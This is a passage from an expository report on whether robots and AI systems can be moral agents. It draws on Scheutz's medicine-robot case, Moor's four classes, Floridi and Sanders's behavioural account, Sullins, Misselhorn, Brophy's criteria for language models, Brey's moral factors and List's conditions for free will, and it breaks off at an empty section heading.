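# Machine moral agency and the line between moral and routine decisions in robots

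## What a moral agent is, and why robots raise the question

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be responsible for what one does. Ordinary adult humans have it, storms and hammers do not, and most philosophers think animals and small children lack it too. Philosophers who ask whether a machine could have it draw on theories of action, mind and responsibility. Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, ask how to build machines that treat people acceptably, and they often use the same terms in a weaker sense. Both groups have a practical reason for their interest because, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, machines have moved beyond the assembly line and now do some of the work of drivers, doctors, credit assessors and soldiers, where a wrong decision can injure someone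 or treat them unjustly.

### The medicine robot

In 2014 Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, described a military robot ordered to carry urgently needed medicine to a nearby field hospital. On the way, it comes upon a Marine with a fractured leg and can either continue or stop to help. The university's announcement, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), adds a second decision. If the robot stops, it finds that the Marine may die of internal bleeding in the thigh unless it applies traction, a steady pull on the leg. Traction will cause intense pain, so the robot must decide whether it may inflict that pain to try to save the Marine's life.

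Route Fifty's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* gives a slightly different version of the case, in which the robot would have to drop its cargo to carry the soldier. Helping the soldier then requires a greater sacrifice, since the medicine stays on the roadside, whereas in the Tufts version it might only arrive late.

Scheutz was leading a project, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, to build robots that could override their planned actions on moral grounds. His colleague Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, explained why robots might need this ability. People build an autonomous robot so that they do not have to tell it what to do, and no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every situation it will meet. The order to deliver the medicine, for instance, may not cover injured Marines. A robot without moral software would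 drive past an injured Marine, but driving past also has consequences for the Marine.

The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the robot is a moral agent, which depends on what the robot is like. The other is whether its decision is a moral one, which depends on what is at stake on that road and for whom.

A human medic in the robot's place would be a moral agent all day, but many of the medic's decisions would have no moral weight, such as whether to pass a pothole on the left or the right when both sides are clear. The decision whether to stop for the Marine would have moral weight. If the medic were replaced by a robot that nobody would call a moral agent, a machine that follows a fixed route and brakes for obstacles, the pothole decision would still be routine and the decision about the Marine would still be just as grave. The Marine's injury would be the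 same, so the Marine could bleed to death if the robot went on, and patients at the hospital could suffer if it stopped.

"Decision" here means only that something settles which of several open courses a person or machine takes, however that happens. In this sense, a robot of this kind can face a moral decision even if it is a mere mechanism. Someone might object that only agents decide things. They can say instead that the robot's program settles a moral question, and it is still worth asking whether a program should settle it.

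A machine's moral agency also would not settle which decisions people should give it. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler imagines machines that meet all the standard criteria for moral agency but feel nothing, and argues that people would still have grounds to require that humans make certain decisions. Philosophers have proposed various tests for whether a decision is a moral one, but the Marine's case is clear enough without them for now.

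### Agents, patients and minds

An agent is something that acts towards goals. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. What else an agent needs is disputed. On some minimal accounts, a bacterium and a simple reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, are both agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), accept the bacterium, which steers towards nutrients and away from harm, but reject current AI systems because, they argue, designers fixed the systems' objectives. Engineers usually use the term less strictly, and in their sense the medicine robot is clearly an agent.

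Most philosophers of action use a more demanding idea of moral agency, which involves intentional states. An intentional state is a state that is about something, such as the medic's belief that the hospital lies beyond the ridge, desire to get there before dark, or intention to take the left fork. The term is wider than "on purpose", since a belief is an intentional state even if nobody formed it deliberately. On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if states like these cause it in the right way. Whether a robot acts in this stricter sense may therefore depend on whether its stored map and delivery goal amount to a belief and a desire.

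Not every agent is a moral agent. A patch of ice that makes a pedestrian fall has done nothing wrong, because ice does not act. A bear that takes food from campers does act, but blaming it for theft would be a mistake. Toddlers are closer to being moral agents, but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, classes them as agents who are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts.

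A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. The Marine is both a moral patient and a moral agent, while a newborn baby is only a moral patient. On the common view every moral agent is also a moral patient, but machines might be exceptions. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out a future machine with a limited form of moral agency and no consciousness. They think only conscious beings can be moral patients, so on their view nobody could wrong such a machine. Whether the medicine robot would be to blame for driving past is a separate question from whether its commanders would wrong it by sending it through a minefield.

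Consciousness also has two senses. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of burning one's hand. Access consciousness is the availability of information within a system for reasoning and action, whether or not the system feels anything. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an imaginary "zombie", a being that works exactly as a human does but has no experience. It screams and snatches its hand from a hot stove but feels no pain. If the robot's camera registers the Marine, and its planner and memory can both use the result, the robot has at least the beginnings of access consciousness, but this doesn't settle whether it feels anything. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency; the dispute is over whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary too.

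### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can carry out a complex program in response to its surroundings without a person controlling it at the time. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, unlike a remote-controlled car. The medicine robot is also autonomous when nobody is steering it.

In philosophy, autonomy means self-government, which requires much more. Formosa and colleagues divide the usual requirements into two groups. First, the values and desires a person acts on must be their own, not the product of manipulation or oppression. Second, the person must have certain abilities and attitudes, such as the ability to reflect critically on those values and some self-respect. Some philosophers add that the person needs a decent range of options. In Joseph Raz's example, a man stuck in a pit can choose to drink his drop of water now or later, but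 that choice hardly lets him direct his life.

By this standard, the medicine robot as Scheutz describes it is far from autonomous. It did not choose its errand, and nothing in the case suggests that it could consider whether such errands are worth running. Formosa and colleagues place both kinds of autonomy on a single spectrum, with independent machines near the bottom and some mature humans at the top, but being near the bottom is no evidence that a machine has the kind of autonomy found at the top. Someone who concludes that the robot is answerable for leaving the Marine because it is autonomous has confused the engineer's sense of the word with the philosopher's.

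### What people have meant by "moral agent"

Philosophers define "moral agent" in different ways. Vinit Haksar defined moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and added that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defined them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, compares these and other definitions and finds eight senses of the term, at least some of which can apply without the others. The important senses for robots are having duties, being open to blame and acting competently.

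A being can have duties without being open to blame. For example, Lennie, in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment. He kills animals, and eventually a person, without quite meaning to, and knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler holds that Lennie acts wrongly but is not responsible for it, and she says much the same of children. She calls beings who can do wrong "deontic" moral agents, from the philosophical term for matters of duty, and calls those who can also be blamed "responsible" moral agents.

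A critic might reply that children are responsible to a lesser degree, so the extra category is unnecessary. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but a being either is or isn't subject to moral standards, even if some of its acts are only partly wrong. She also argues that a man who steals a colleague's dog under coercion has still committed a wrong, even if nobody should blame him. This example is weaker evidence than Lennie, because the man is an ordinary adult with an excuse, and it takes a further step to get from one excusable act to a being that is never blameworthy.

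Moral competence is distinct from both moral agency and moral patiency. In *Teaching robots right from wrong*, Scheutz describes it, roughly, as the ability to learn the laws and conventions that most people accept, to reason and act by them, and to discuss them with others. A robot might do all of that, and stop for the Marine exactly when thoughtful people think it should, without anyone supposing that it had a duty to stop or deserved credit for stopping. Conversely, a callous adult may handle moral matters very badly and still be the sort of person we blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people describe language models, also treats moral competence as a separate concept from the other two.

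The phrase "artificial moral agent" is subject to the same confusion. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, uses it for systems that can make moral decisions and act on them, the looser sense common in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues found the phrase so open to dispute that they used "ethical machine" in their survey instead. Semler sees a risk that people will misunderstand one another, and that the label will give a machine with some moral rules in its software an unwarranted standing.

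In this report, "moral agent" means a being that is able to act for moral reasons and to bear moral responsibility for what it does. This is close to Semler's definition. Both conditions are required, so Lennie is not a moral agent, and neither is a robot that applies moral rules but is not answerable for the result. A looser definition would make it easier for robots to qualify, but calling a robot a moral agent would then no longer imply that anyone could blame it.

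### Moor's four classes of machine

Most writers on machine moral agency still use the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines, which *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out. An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine qualifies because it is designed to check the account and pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for an example and chose Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* makes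 ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The medicine robot could belong to any of the lower classes, depending on how its makers build it. If it only delivers medicine, it has an ethical impact. If it brakes for people on the road, it is an implicit ethical agent. If it weighs the Marine's injury against the needs of the hospital, it is an explicit one. Roboticists have applied the scheme to real machines in much this way. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes a robot that simulates the consequences of its possible actions, then uses Moor's classes to discuss how far such a robot has got towards moral agency.

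The dispute over machine moral agency is about full ethical agents, and Moor preferred to set it aside. He thought explicit ethical agents were sophisticated enough to be worth building but not so sophisticated that they might never exist, and he saw no need to settle the metaphysical questions before working on robot ethics.

But his scheme blurs the line in one place. He wrote that explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics, not merely according to it, which sounds much like acting for moral reasons. Yet he also allowed that talk of a robot's beliefs and desires might only be a useful way to predict its behavior. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Wandmacher (2016) goes further in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that the weaker "agents" in the scheme are not agents. The classes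 are best read as a description of what different machines do. They leave the question of agency open for every class but the last.

### The conditions for moral agency

Disagreement about that last class is very much alive. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that large language models are moral agents, partly because their outputs are neither guided by reasons nor commitments of their own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists a number of recent authors who lean the other way, and who hold that AI systems may have beliefs and desires, or even moral understanding. Much of the argument is about which conditions a moral agent must meet. The ones that philosophers propose most often are these:

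- It acts, in the sense that its own beliefs, desires and intentions bring about what it does.
- It chooses freely between the courses open to it.
- It governs itself, so that the values behind its actions are its own.
- It has moral concepts, and can tell a moral wrong from a breach of mere convention.
- It responds to moral reasons, which means that it recognises them as reasons and would decide differently if they were different.
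- It understands why an act is wrong, beyond knowing that it is.
- It has phenomenal consciousness.
- It has moral emotions, such as guilt or sympathy.
- It can answer to others for its conduct, and they can fairly praise or blame it.

The conditions overlap, and authors choose different ones. Himma requires agency, free choice, deliberation about what one ought to do, and the ability to understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. He thinks all of this requires consciousness. John Sullins, writing about robots, requires only autonomy, intentionality and responsibility. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require the least, judging moral agency by behaviour alone.

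## Moral agency judged by behaviour alone

People usually treat one another as moral agents on the basis of behaviour, and assume that the usual beliefs and intentions lie behind it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) drop this assumption and argue that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". Floridi (2013) restated the argument in *The Ethics of Information* and replied to critics.

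### Choosing what to observe

The argument rests on a tool from computer science called the level of abstraction, which is the set of observables someone chooses to describe a system. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a stated meaning, such as the temperature of a hospital ward in degrees. Floridi imagines three guests at a party discussing something that, to a newcomer, could be a car, a motorcycle or an aeroplane. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single owner, an amateur mechanic says the engine is not the original, and an economist complains about the price of spare parts. Each guest describes it at a different level of abstraction, and the descriptions do not conflict.

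Floridi argues that a word like "agent" has no definition that holds at every level of abstraction, so the level must be chosen first. He follows Alan Turing, who asked what a machine would have to do in a typed conversation to pass as a person, instead of trying to define intelligence. For agency, Floridi starts with very few observables. At that level, an agent is anything that changes its surroundings, which includes both an ordinary woman called Alice and an earthquake. He then adds observables until the earthquake no longer qualifies.

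### Three criteria for an agent

At the level that Floridi and Sanders settle on, an agent meets three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other, for example through input and output.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next, so that it appears to learn from experience.

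Autonomy in this sense is weaker even than the engineer's, since a swinging pendulum has it.

Floridi illustrates the criteria by sorting objects according to what a video camera would record in thirty seconds. A rock meets none of the three. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the room, and he counts it as adaptable, but it does nothing unless the temperature changes, so it lacks autonomy and is not an agent. He is not quite consistent about thermostats, because he later denies adaptability to a more sophisticated one that monitors hospital patients as well as the air. He could say that the observers in the two cases see different things, but he does not explain which difference matters. The hospital thermostat would become an agent if it could also revise its own criteria for turning on the heat.

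His learning program is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads inside that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the right box. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it played. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, and eventually Menace stops losing.

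Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches one game sees it respond to its opponent and choose among moves, but sees no learning, so it fails on adaptability. Someone who watches a long tournament sees its play improve, and for that observer it is an agent. A third observer, who can look into the boxes and has the operator's manual, sees that its play changed because the number of beads changed, while the procedure stayed the same. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

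The same test applies to the medicine robot from Scheutz's example. Suppose it records how long each track takes and gradually comes to prefer the faster ones. Hospital staff who watch it for a month see it brake for obstacles, replan its route while parked, and change its habits, so to them it is an agent. An engineer who reads its software sees it apply a fixed formula to a growing table of journey times, so to the engineer it is no more an agent than Menace with its boxes open. Suppose a different robot never learns, but its makers have given it a rule to stop for injured people. Neither the staff nor the engineer would see it adapt.

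### From agent to moral agent

To be a moral agent, an agent only has to be capable of "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. Floridi explains good and evil in terms of whether an action enriches or impoverishes the "infosphere", roughly all of reality considered as information. A reader can accept the definition of a moral agent without accepting this account of good and evil.

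Floridi tests the rule on two unnamed carers in a hospital, whom an observer watches through a security camera. Both record the patient's condition, make decisions based on old and new information, and revise their procedures when treatments fail. One kills the patient and the other cures her. The observer knows neither carer's identity and cannot tell which is the human and which is the program. Floridi concludes that anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence must say the same of the program.

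The conclusion seems less natural when applied to the two medicine robots. The robot that learns faster routes can delay a delivery and so harm patients, so it counts as a moral agent, though nothing in its software concerns right and wrong. The robot that stops for the Marine does not count as one because it does not learn. Moor would have ranked them the other way round, since only the second has ethics built into its design. Adaptability greatly affects whether engineers can foresee what a machine will do, but it has no obvious connection with morality.

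A system can be a moral agent without being good. Floridi and Sanders judge whether it is good by a threshold. A function turns the values of the observables into a number, people agree on a limit for that number, and the agent is good as long as its actions stay within the limit. For the hospital thermostat, the number could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it could be the share of messages sorted wrongly. Every learning filter makes some mistakes, so Floridi suggests allowing a fixed percentage of errors rather than none.

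The medicine robot counts as good when it drives past the Marine if its threshold is the number of minutes by which a delivery may be late, but as bad if someone adds the Marine's survival to the observables. Floridi accepts that human beings set the limit for artificial agents by ethical judgement. They also have to choose which observables the function includes, so people do most of the moral thinking before the robot sets out.

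### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. His view allows this because it separates accountability from responsibility, which most philosophers treat as the same. A system is *accountable* for an action if it is the source of that action and the action is morally qualifiable. It is *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states, and praise and blame make sense only when it is responsible. Oedipus was accountable but not responsible for killing his father, which he had tried hard to avoid. A rescue dog that finds a lost walker is also accountable but not responsible, since to the dog the search is a game.

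He does not distinguish accountability from responsibility entirely consistently. He holds that accountability is necessary for responsibility, but he also says that parents may be responsible for their adult son's behaviour without being accountable for it, because they will not go to prison for his crimes. Here "accountable" seems to mean something closer to "legally liable". This inconsistency does not undermine his main idea, that finding the source of a harm is different from deciding what that source deserves.

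Floridi and Sanders can leave mental states out because they separate finding the source of a harm from judging what that source deserves. Beliefs and intentions bear on what someone deserves, but an investigator can trace a harm to a program without knowing whether the program believes anything. The separation is also useful when no individual is the source of what a program does, as can happen when teams write software, add components from other suppliers and change it after delivery. People can still identify the program as the source and repair or delete it.

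Floridi's second argument is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mental states. Since people identify moral agents by behaviour anyway, he thinks the definition can leave mental states out. This argument is weaker than his first. Doctors diagnosed infections by fever long before they could see bacteria, and they would have been wrong to conclude that an infection is just a fever. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, discuss a rival proposal by Johansson, who keeps the requirement of mental states but recommends presuming that anything that behaves as if it has them does. Her proposal fits everyday practice just as well as Floridi's, without redefining moral agency.

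### Richer accounts from Sullins and Misselhorn

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but asks for behaviour that looks more like a person's. He starts with guide dogs, which he considers a kind of technology because people breed and train them for a purpose. Yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer. He thinks some robots already have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer, although none comes near a dog's intelligence.

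He sets three conditions. The robot must be autonomous in the engineer's sense, so a remotely piloted drone does not qualify. Its behaviour must be complex enough that observers have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And its actions must make sense only if we assume it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. A robot nurse would meet the third condition if people could explain its conduct only by saying that it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. The belief can be merely apparent, as long as whatever takes its place guides the robot when it faces a moral problem.

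The last two conditions have no counterpart in Floridi and Sanders, who avoid the language of intention and treat responsibility as a separate matter. Sullins does not require adaptability, so his conditions give a different result for the two medicine robots. The one that learns routes fails, because observers can explain why it takes the short road without crediting it with a duty. The one that stops for the Marine might pass if it weighed the injury against the delivery in a way that observers could understand only by supposing that it owed something to both. If it followed a simple rule to stop for casualties, it would probably fail, because the rule would fully explain its behaviour.

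Sullins also attaches greater consequences to moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do. A robot that fully met his conditions would have rights as well as responsibilities, and people would have to treat it as a moral equal. That is a lot to grant on the basis of appearances. Floridi and Sanders can set a low bar because being a moral agent, in their sense, does not make a machine deserve blame or credit.

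Catrin Misselhorn's functional account goes beyond outward behaviour. She treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system is itself the origin of what it does and how far it acts for reasons. She judges the first by criteria like those of Floridi and Sanders, and the second by whether the system has internal states that function like beliefs and desires. In the belief–desire–intention model, one way of programming agents, a machine has a store of information about the world and a set of goals, and combines them to select a plan. If the information and goals concern moral matters, such as a patient's wish to be left alone, the system has a functional equivalent of moral reasons and is to that degree a moral agent. She does not think this makes it a full moral agent or a responsible one, since it lacks consciousness and free will.

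Misselhorn's account can distinguish between two machines that Floridi's behavioural test cannot. One medicine robot might work out that the Marine needs help, while another looks up the right response in an enormous table of situations its makers prepared. The two might behave identically on every road, but only the first has anything like a reason for stopping.

### Criteria for opaque language models

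Language models make it harder to look for Misselhorn's functional states, because their processing is spread over billions of numerical parameters and nobody wrote the rules by which they answer. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older tests for artificial moral agents assumed machines with legible rules and do not suit these models. To demand full transparency is to look for a set of intentions that engineers cannot locate. A model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced the answer. Strict predictability and consistency, which are reasonable demands on a rule-based program, would prevent a model from adjusting to the details of a case. Brophy proposes ten criteria instead:

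- *Moral concordance:* its outputs reliably fit widely accepted moral principles and norms, even if they vary in wording or detail.
- *Context sensitivity:* it picks up the social and situational details that matter morally and adjusts to them.
- *Normative integrity:* it stays faithful to a defined set of values, such as fairness, and resists biases from its training data.
- *Metaethical awareness:* it respects the fact that people hold different moral outlooks.
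- *System resilience:* it keeps behaving acceptably when people try to make it misbehave.
- *Trustworthiness:* it gives the public grounds to rely on it, which depends on several of the other criteria.
- *Corrigibility:* people can correct it, and it changes in response.
- *Partial transparency:* it gives a useful if incomplete account of why it reached a decision.
- *Functional autonomy:* it can operate independently within ethical limits.
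- *Moral imagination:* it can go beyond the moral ideas in its training data.

The list is meant to meet a practical need, because companies and public bodies already use such models where their answers affect people, and they need criteria they can check. Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary self-driving public bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, handled the bus's dilemmas impressively.

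Brophy uses much the same kind of evidence as Floridi and Sanders but rejects their conclusion. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and says that they *simulate* moral agency. He thinks a model can still be fit for a morally serious job if it reliably does what a decent human would do in its place. His list is much closer to what people care about in moral conduct than interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are, but it is harder to apply. Brophy admits that nobody can yet measure corrigibility or moral imagination well in open-ended settings, and normative integrity, which he defines partly as *internal* coherence, is difficult to establish from outputs alone. A model could give fair answers in every test because fairness guides it, or because the tests resemble its training data.

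### Has the subject changed?

Critics say that Floridi and Sanders have changed the meaning of "moral agent". Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, defends the standard conception, on which a moral agent can reason about right and wrong and is responsible for what it does. He finds it unsatisfactory to drop responsibility, because philosophers have always tied moral agency closely to it. Himma uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" as synonyms, which makes it even harder to separate moral agency from responsibility.

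Floridi calls the demand for responsibility a "juridical fallacy" because it treats all moral guidance as though it were a trial. Parents correct a two-year-old who hits her brother, identifying her as the source of the harm and telling her what she should do, long before she is responsible for anything. He also complains that philosophers explain agency by freedom and intentionality, which he considers more obscure than agency itself.

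The toddler example shows that people can evaluate and guide conduct without assigning blame, but not that the toddler is already a moral agent. Parents correct her partly because they expect her to become one. Floridi himself compares repairing a harmful program to raising a river's banks after a flood, and nobody calls the river a moral agent. "Moral good or evil" is also hardly less obscure than "intention", and explaining it in terms of the infosphere, as he does, doesn't help.

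So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks Floridi and Sanders showed that machines are moral agents in the ordinary sense. If a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible, Floridi and Sanders do not argue that a program qualifies. The objection does not refute their narrower claim that some machines are sources of good and harm in their own right and that people should assess them as such. A critic can accept that claim and ask for a different name. Brey suggests "quasi-moral agent" for machines that can deliberate about moral matters but cannot be responsible.

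### Who chooses the level?

The other main objection is that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is observed. The same matchboxes made Menace an agent to the tournament spectator but not to the person with the manual. Floridi says much the same of commercial software, which can be an agent to users who have no access to its code and stop being one when they can read it. On this view, a company could end its product's moral agency by publishing the source code.

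*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses this feature to argue against Floridi and Sanders. Suppose an agent follows a table of instructions that it cannot modify. A user may see no difference between the agent and a person, but its designer can see the table, and at the designer's level it is not a moral agent.

Floridi has a good reply to part of this. If a complete description of the mechanism ruled out moral agency, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents, since someone could describe a human brain in the same way. He also denies that all levels of abstraction are equally good, because people choose a level for a purpose and some serve it better than others. For example, Alice can give her telephone number with or without the country code, depending on who is asking, but a string of letters would be useless. Sullins adds a test that may help. He holds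 that a robot that appears autonomous from many points of view is a more robust moral agent than one that appears so from only one.

This doesn't explain why the right level should contain these three criteria. Floridi requires a level at which an adult human counts as a moral agent. But Alice would also pass at a level that includes giving reasons for what she did, listening to objections and changing her mind, all of which an observer can see and hear. Menace would fail there on behaviour alone. The choice between the two levels has to depend on the purpose, and Floridi's is to trace good and harm to their source in systems where many people and programs act together. His criteria may be adequate for that. Someone who wants to know whether a robot could be trusted with the decision about the Marine has a different purpose and needs other observables.

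### Moral factors instead of moral agents

Brey thinks people can recognise the moral importance of machines without calling them agents. He argues mainly against the view that even a speed bump is a moral agent because it enforces a rule about safe driving, a more radical view than Floridi and Sanders's. He agrees that speed bumps matter morally. But calling both a speed bump and a police officer "moral agents" hides a difference between them. Drivers can argue with an officer who waves them down, whereas the only way to change what a speed bump does is to rebuild or remove it.

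Brey proposes the term *moral factor* for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or influences someone's behaviour. A factor is positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and it can be intentional or accidental. For safe driving, the officer and the speed bump are both intentional positive factors. A pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental positive factor, and oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative one. Brey calls the study of such networks of people and things *structural ethics*, and intends it to complement the ordinary ethics of individuals. Judging whether a camera system protects privacy, for instance, involves looking at the software, the operators, their instructions and who can enter the room with the screens. When something goes wrong, only the people in the network bear responsibility.

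On this approach, the medicine robot is an intentional positive factor in treating the hospital's patients. If it drives past the Marine because nobody thought about casualties on the road, it is also an accidental negative factor in what happens to him. An investigator would then examine the wording of the order, the choice of sensors and the lack of a radio link to a medic, any of which the army could change. This is more useful than deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. However, the term "factor" is too broad, since it covers both a pothole and a machine that reasons about triage. Brey needs the category of "quasi-moral agents" to distinguish them, which again raises the question of which machines belong in it.

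### Starting from human practices

Behdadi and Munthe would set aside the question of whether machines can be moral agents. They reviewed the dispute between the standard view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and the functionalist view of Floridi and Sanders. They found that the two sides use central terms so differently that it is often unclear whether they disagree. They rename Floridi and Sanders's "autonomy" as "independence" to distinguish it from the philosophers' sense. They also found the debate of little help to people who have to decide what to do with actual machines.

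They propose asking how far machines *should* take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. This question is about what people ought to do, and its answer can differ between practices. An army might decide that a medicine robot should have to explain why it left a casualty, because the explanation helps prevent further deaths, but that formally reprimanding the robot would be pointless.

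The proposal lets people write rules for a field hospital without waiting for a theory of mind. But it soon has to rely on the disputed conditions, because whether reprimands and explanations are useful depends on what the machine is like inside. A reprimand is pointless if the robot cannot understand it or change because of it, and the robot's explanation is useful only if it reflects what actually made the robot drive on.

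## Intention, choice and control in machines

A robot's inner workings matter partly because the standard theory of action, which philosophers usually trace to Donald Davidson, counts a movement as an action when beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives the example of a guest who spills coffee on an expensive carpet. The spill is an accident if someone bumps into him, but an action if he tips the cup because he wants to damage the carpet and believes that coffee will do it.

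The words "in the right way" exclude some odd cases. The thought of ruining the carpet might alarm the guest so much that his hand shakes and the coffee spills. His desire caused the spill, but he did not tip the cup. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is, though many think the intention has to guide the movement from start to finish.

If the medicine robot's delivery goal and map lead its planner to select the left fork, and its wheels then turn left, the turn is at least a candidate for an action. If the route calculation overheats the processor and the fault locks a wheel, the robot may also swerve left, but its goal has caused the swerve only by accident. Feeling is not part of the theory, and Semler argues that action does not require it. But the theory provides no test for whether the robot's goal is a desire and its map is a belief.

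### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on the "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent. An observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. For example, someone who knows that a bridge is down and that a robot's camera has registered this can predict, without knowing anything about the robot's software, that it will take another road. Dennett held that being "usefully and voluminously" predictable in this way is enough to make something an intentional system.

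Dennett defined having beliefs and desires as being a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as an agent, which seems to make beliefs depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps this test but treats success only as evidence that a system has beliefs and desires. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Physicists believe in gravity for much the same reason, since they cannot explain how things move without it. On List's version, we could predict a system perfectly well as an agent and still be wrong that it has beliefs and desires.

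### List's three conditions for free will

List uses this method to ask whether a machine could have free will. He sets three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and together sufficient:

- *Intentional agency:* the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* it has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control:* its intentional states are what make the difference to what it does.

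He thinks judges already rely on something like these conditions when they hold a murderer responsible but excuse a sleepwalker who injures someone.

Some philosophers think an act can be free even if the person couldn't have done otherwise. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. People regard this as a free act although, by his own account, he couldn't have done anything else. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't willing to do.

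Causal control depends on two claims about what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention is the difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of firing in her neurons usually fails this test. If one neuron had fired a moment later, she would have had the same intention and still raised her arm. The intention therefore explains the vote better than the exact firing pattern does, even though it consists only of activity in her brain.

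List denies that a thermostat has free will, although on a generous reading it seems to meet all three conditions. It "believes" that the room is at 17 degrees, "wants" it at 20, can switch the heating on or off, and would do something else if its setting were different. But List also requires that an explanation in terms of choice be clearly better than any other. For a thermostat, that explanation is no better than saying that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a circuit.

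A route planner is a harder case, because it has a map, the goal of finding the quickest route, and a set of routes to compare. List does not discuss route planners, but he does discuss a chess computer that selects the best move by a fixed formula. He says it can be described equally well, without mentioning choice, as a function that takes each position on the board to the next. A route planner is also a function, which takes two places and a map and returns a list of roads. However, List admits in a footnote that if such a function can only be stated by mentioning the quantity that the program maximises, the description may still include a goal. Nobody could write out every route in the country, and the short way to describe the planner is to say that it finds the quickest one. If the planner lacks free will, a better reason may be that its only options are which route to return. List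 allows that free will comes in degrees, so he could say that the planner has almost none.

A current AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model inside software that lets it plan, remember, use tools and keep working on a task. *Artificial Persons* describes how one such model, Mythos Preview, found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working exploits for them, almost always without human guidance after the first instruction. An engineer explaining why the model moved from one piece of code to another would naturally say that it was looking for a flaw and had not found one. A description of billions of arithmetic operations would be accurate but would not answer the question. The engineer can also ask why the model tried one exploit and not another, which assumes that it could have tried either.

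People can test whether such an agent has causal control. They can change its goal, for example by asking it to repair a flaw instead of exploiting it, and see whether its actions change to match. They can also keep the goal and change irrelevant details, such as the wording of the request. If a trivial change of wording makes the agent do something very different, its goal does not control its actions. List doesn't say whether any current system has free will, but on his conditions an agent that passes these tests has a far stronger claim to it than a route planner.

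### Determinism, predictability and programming

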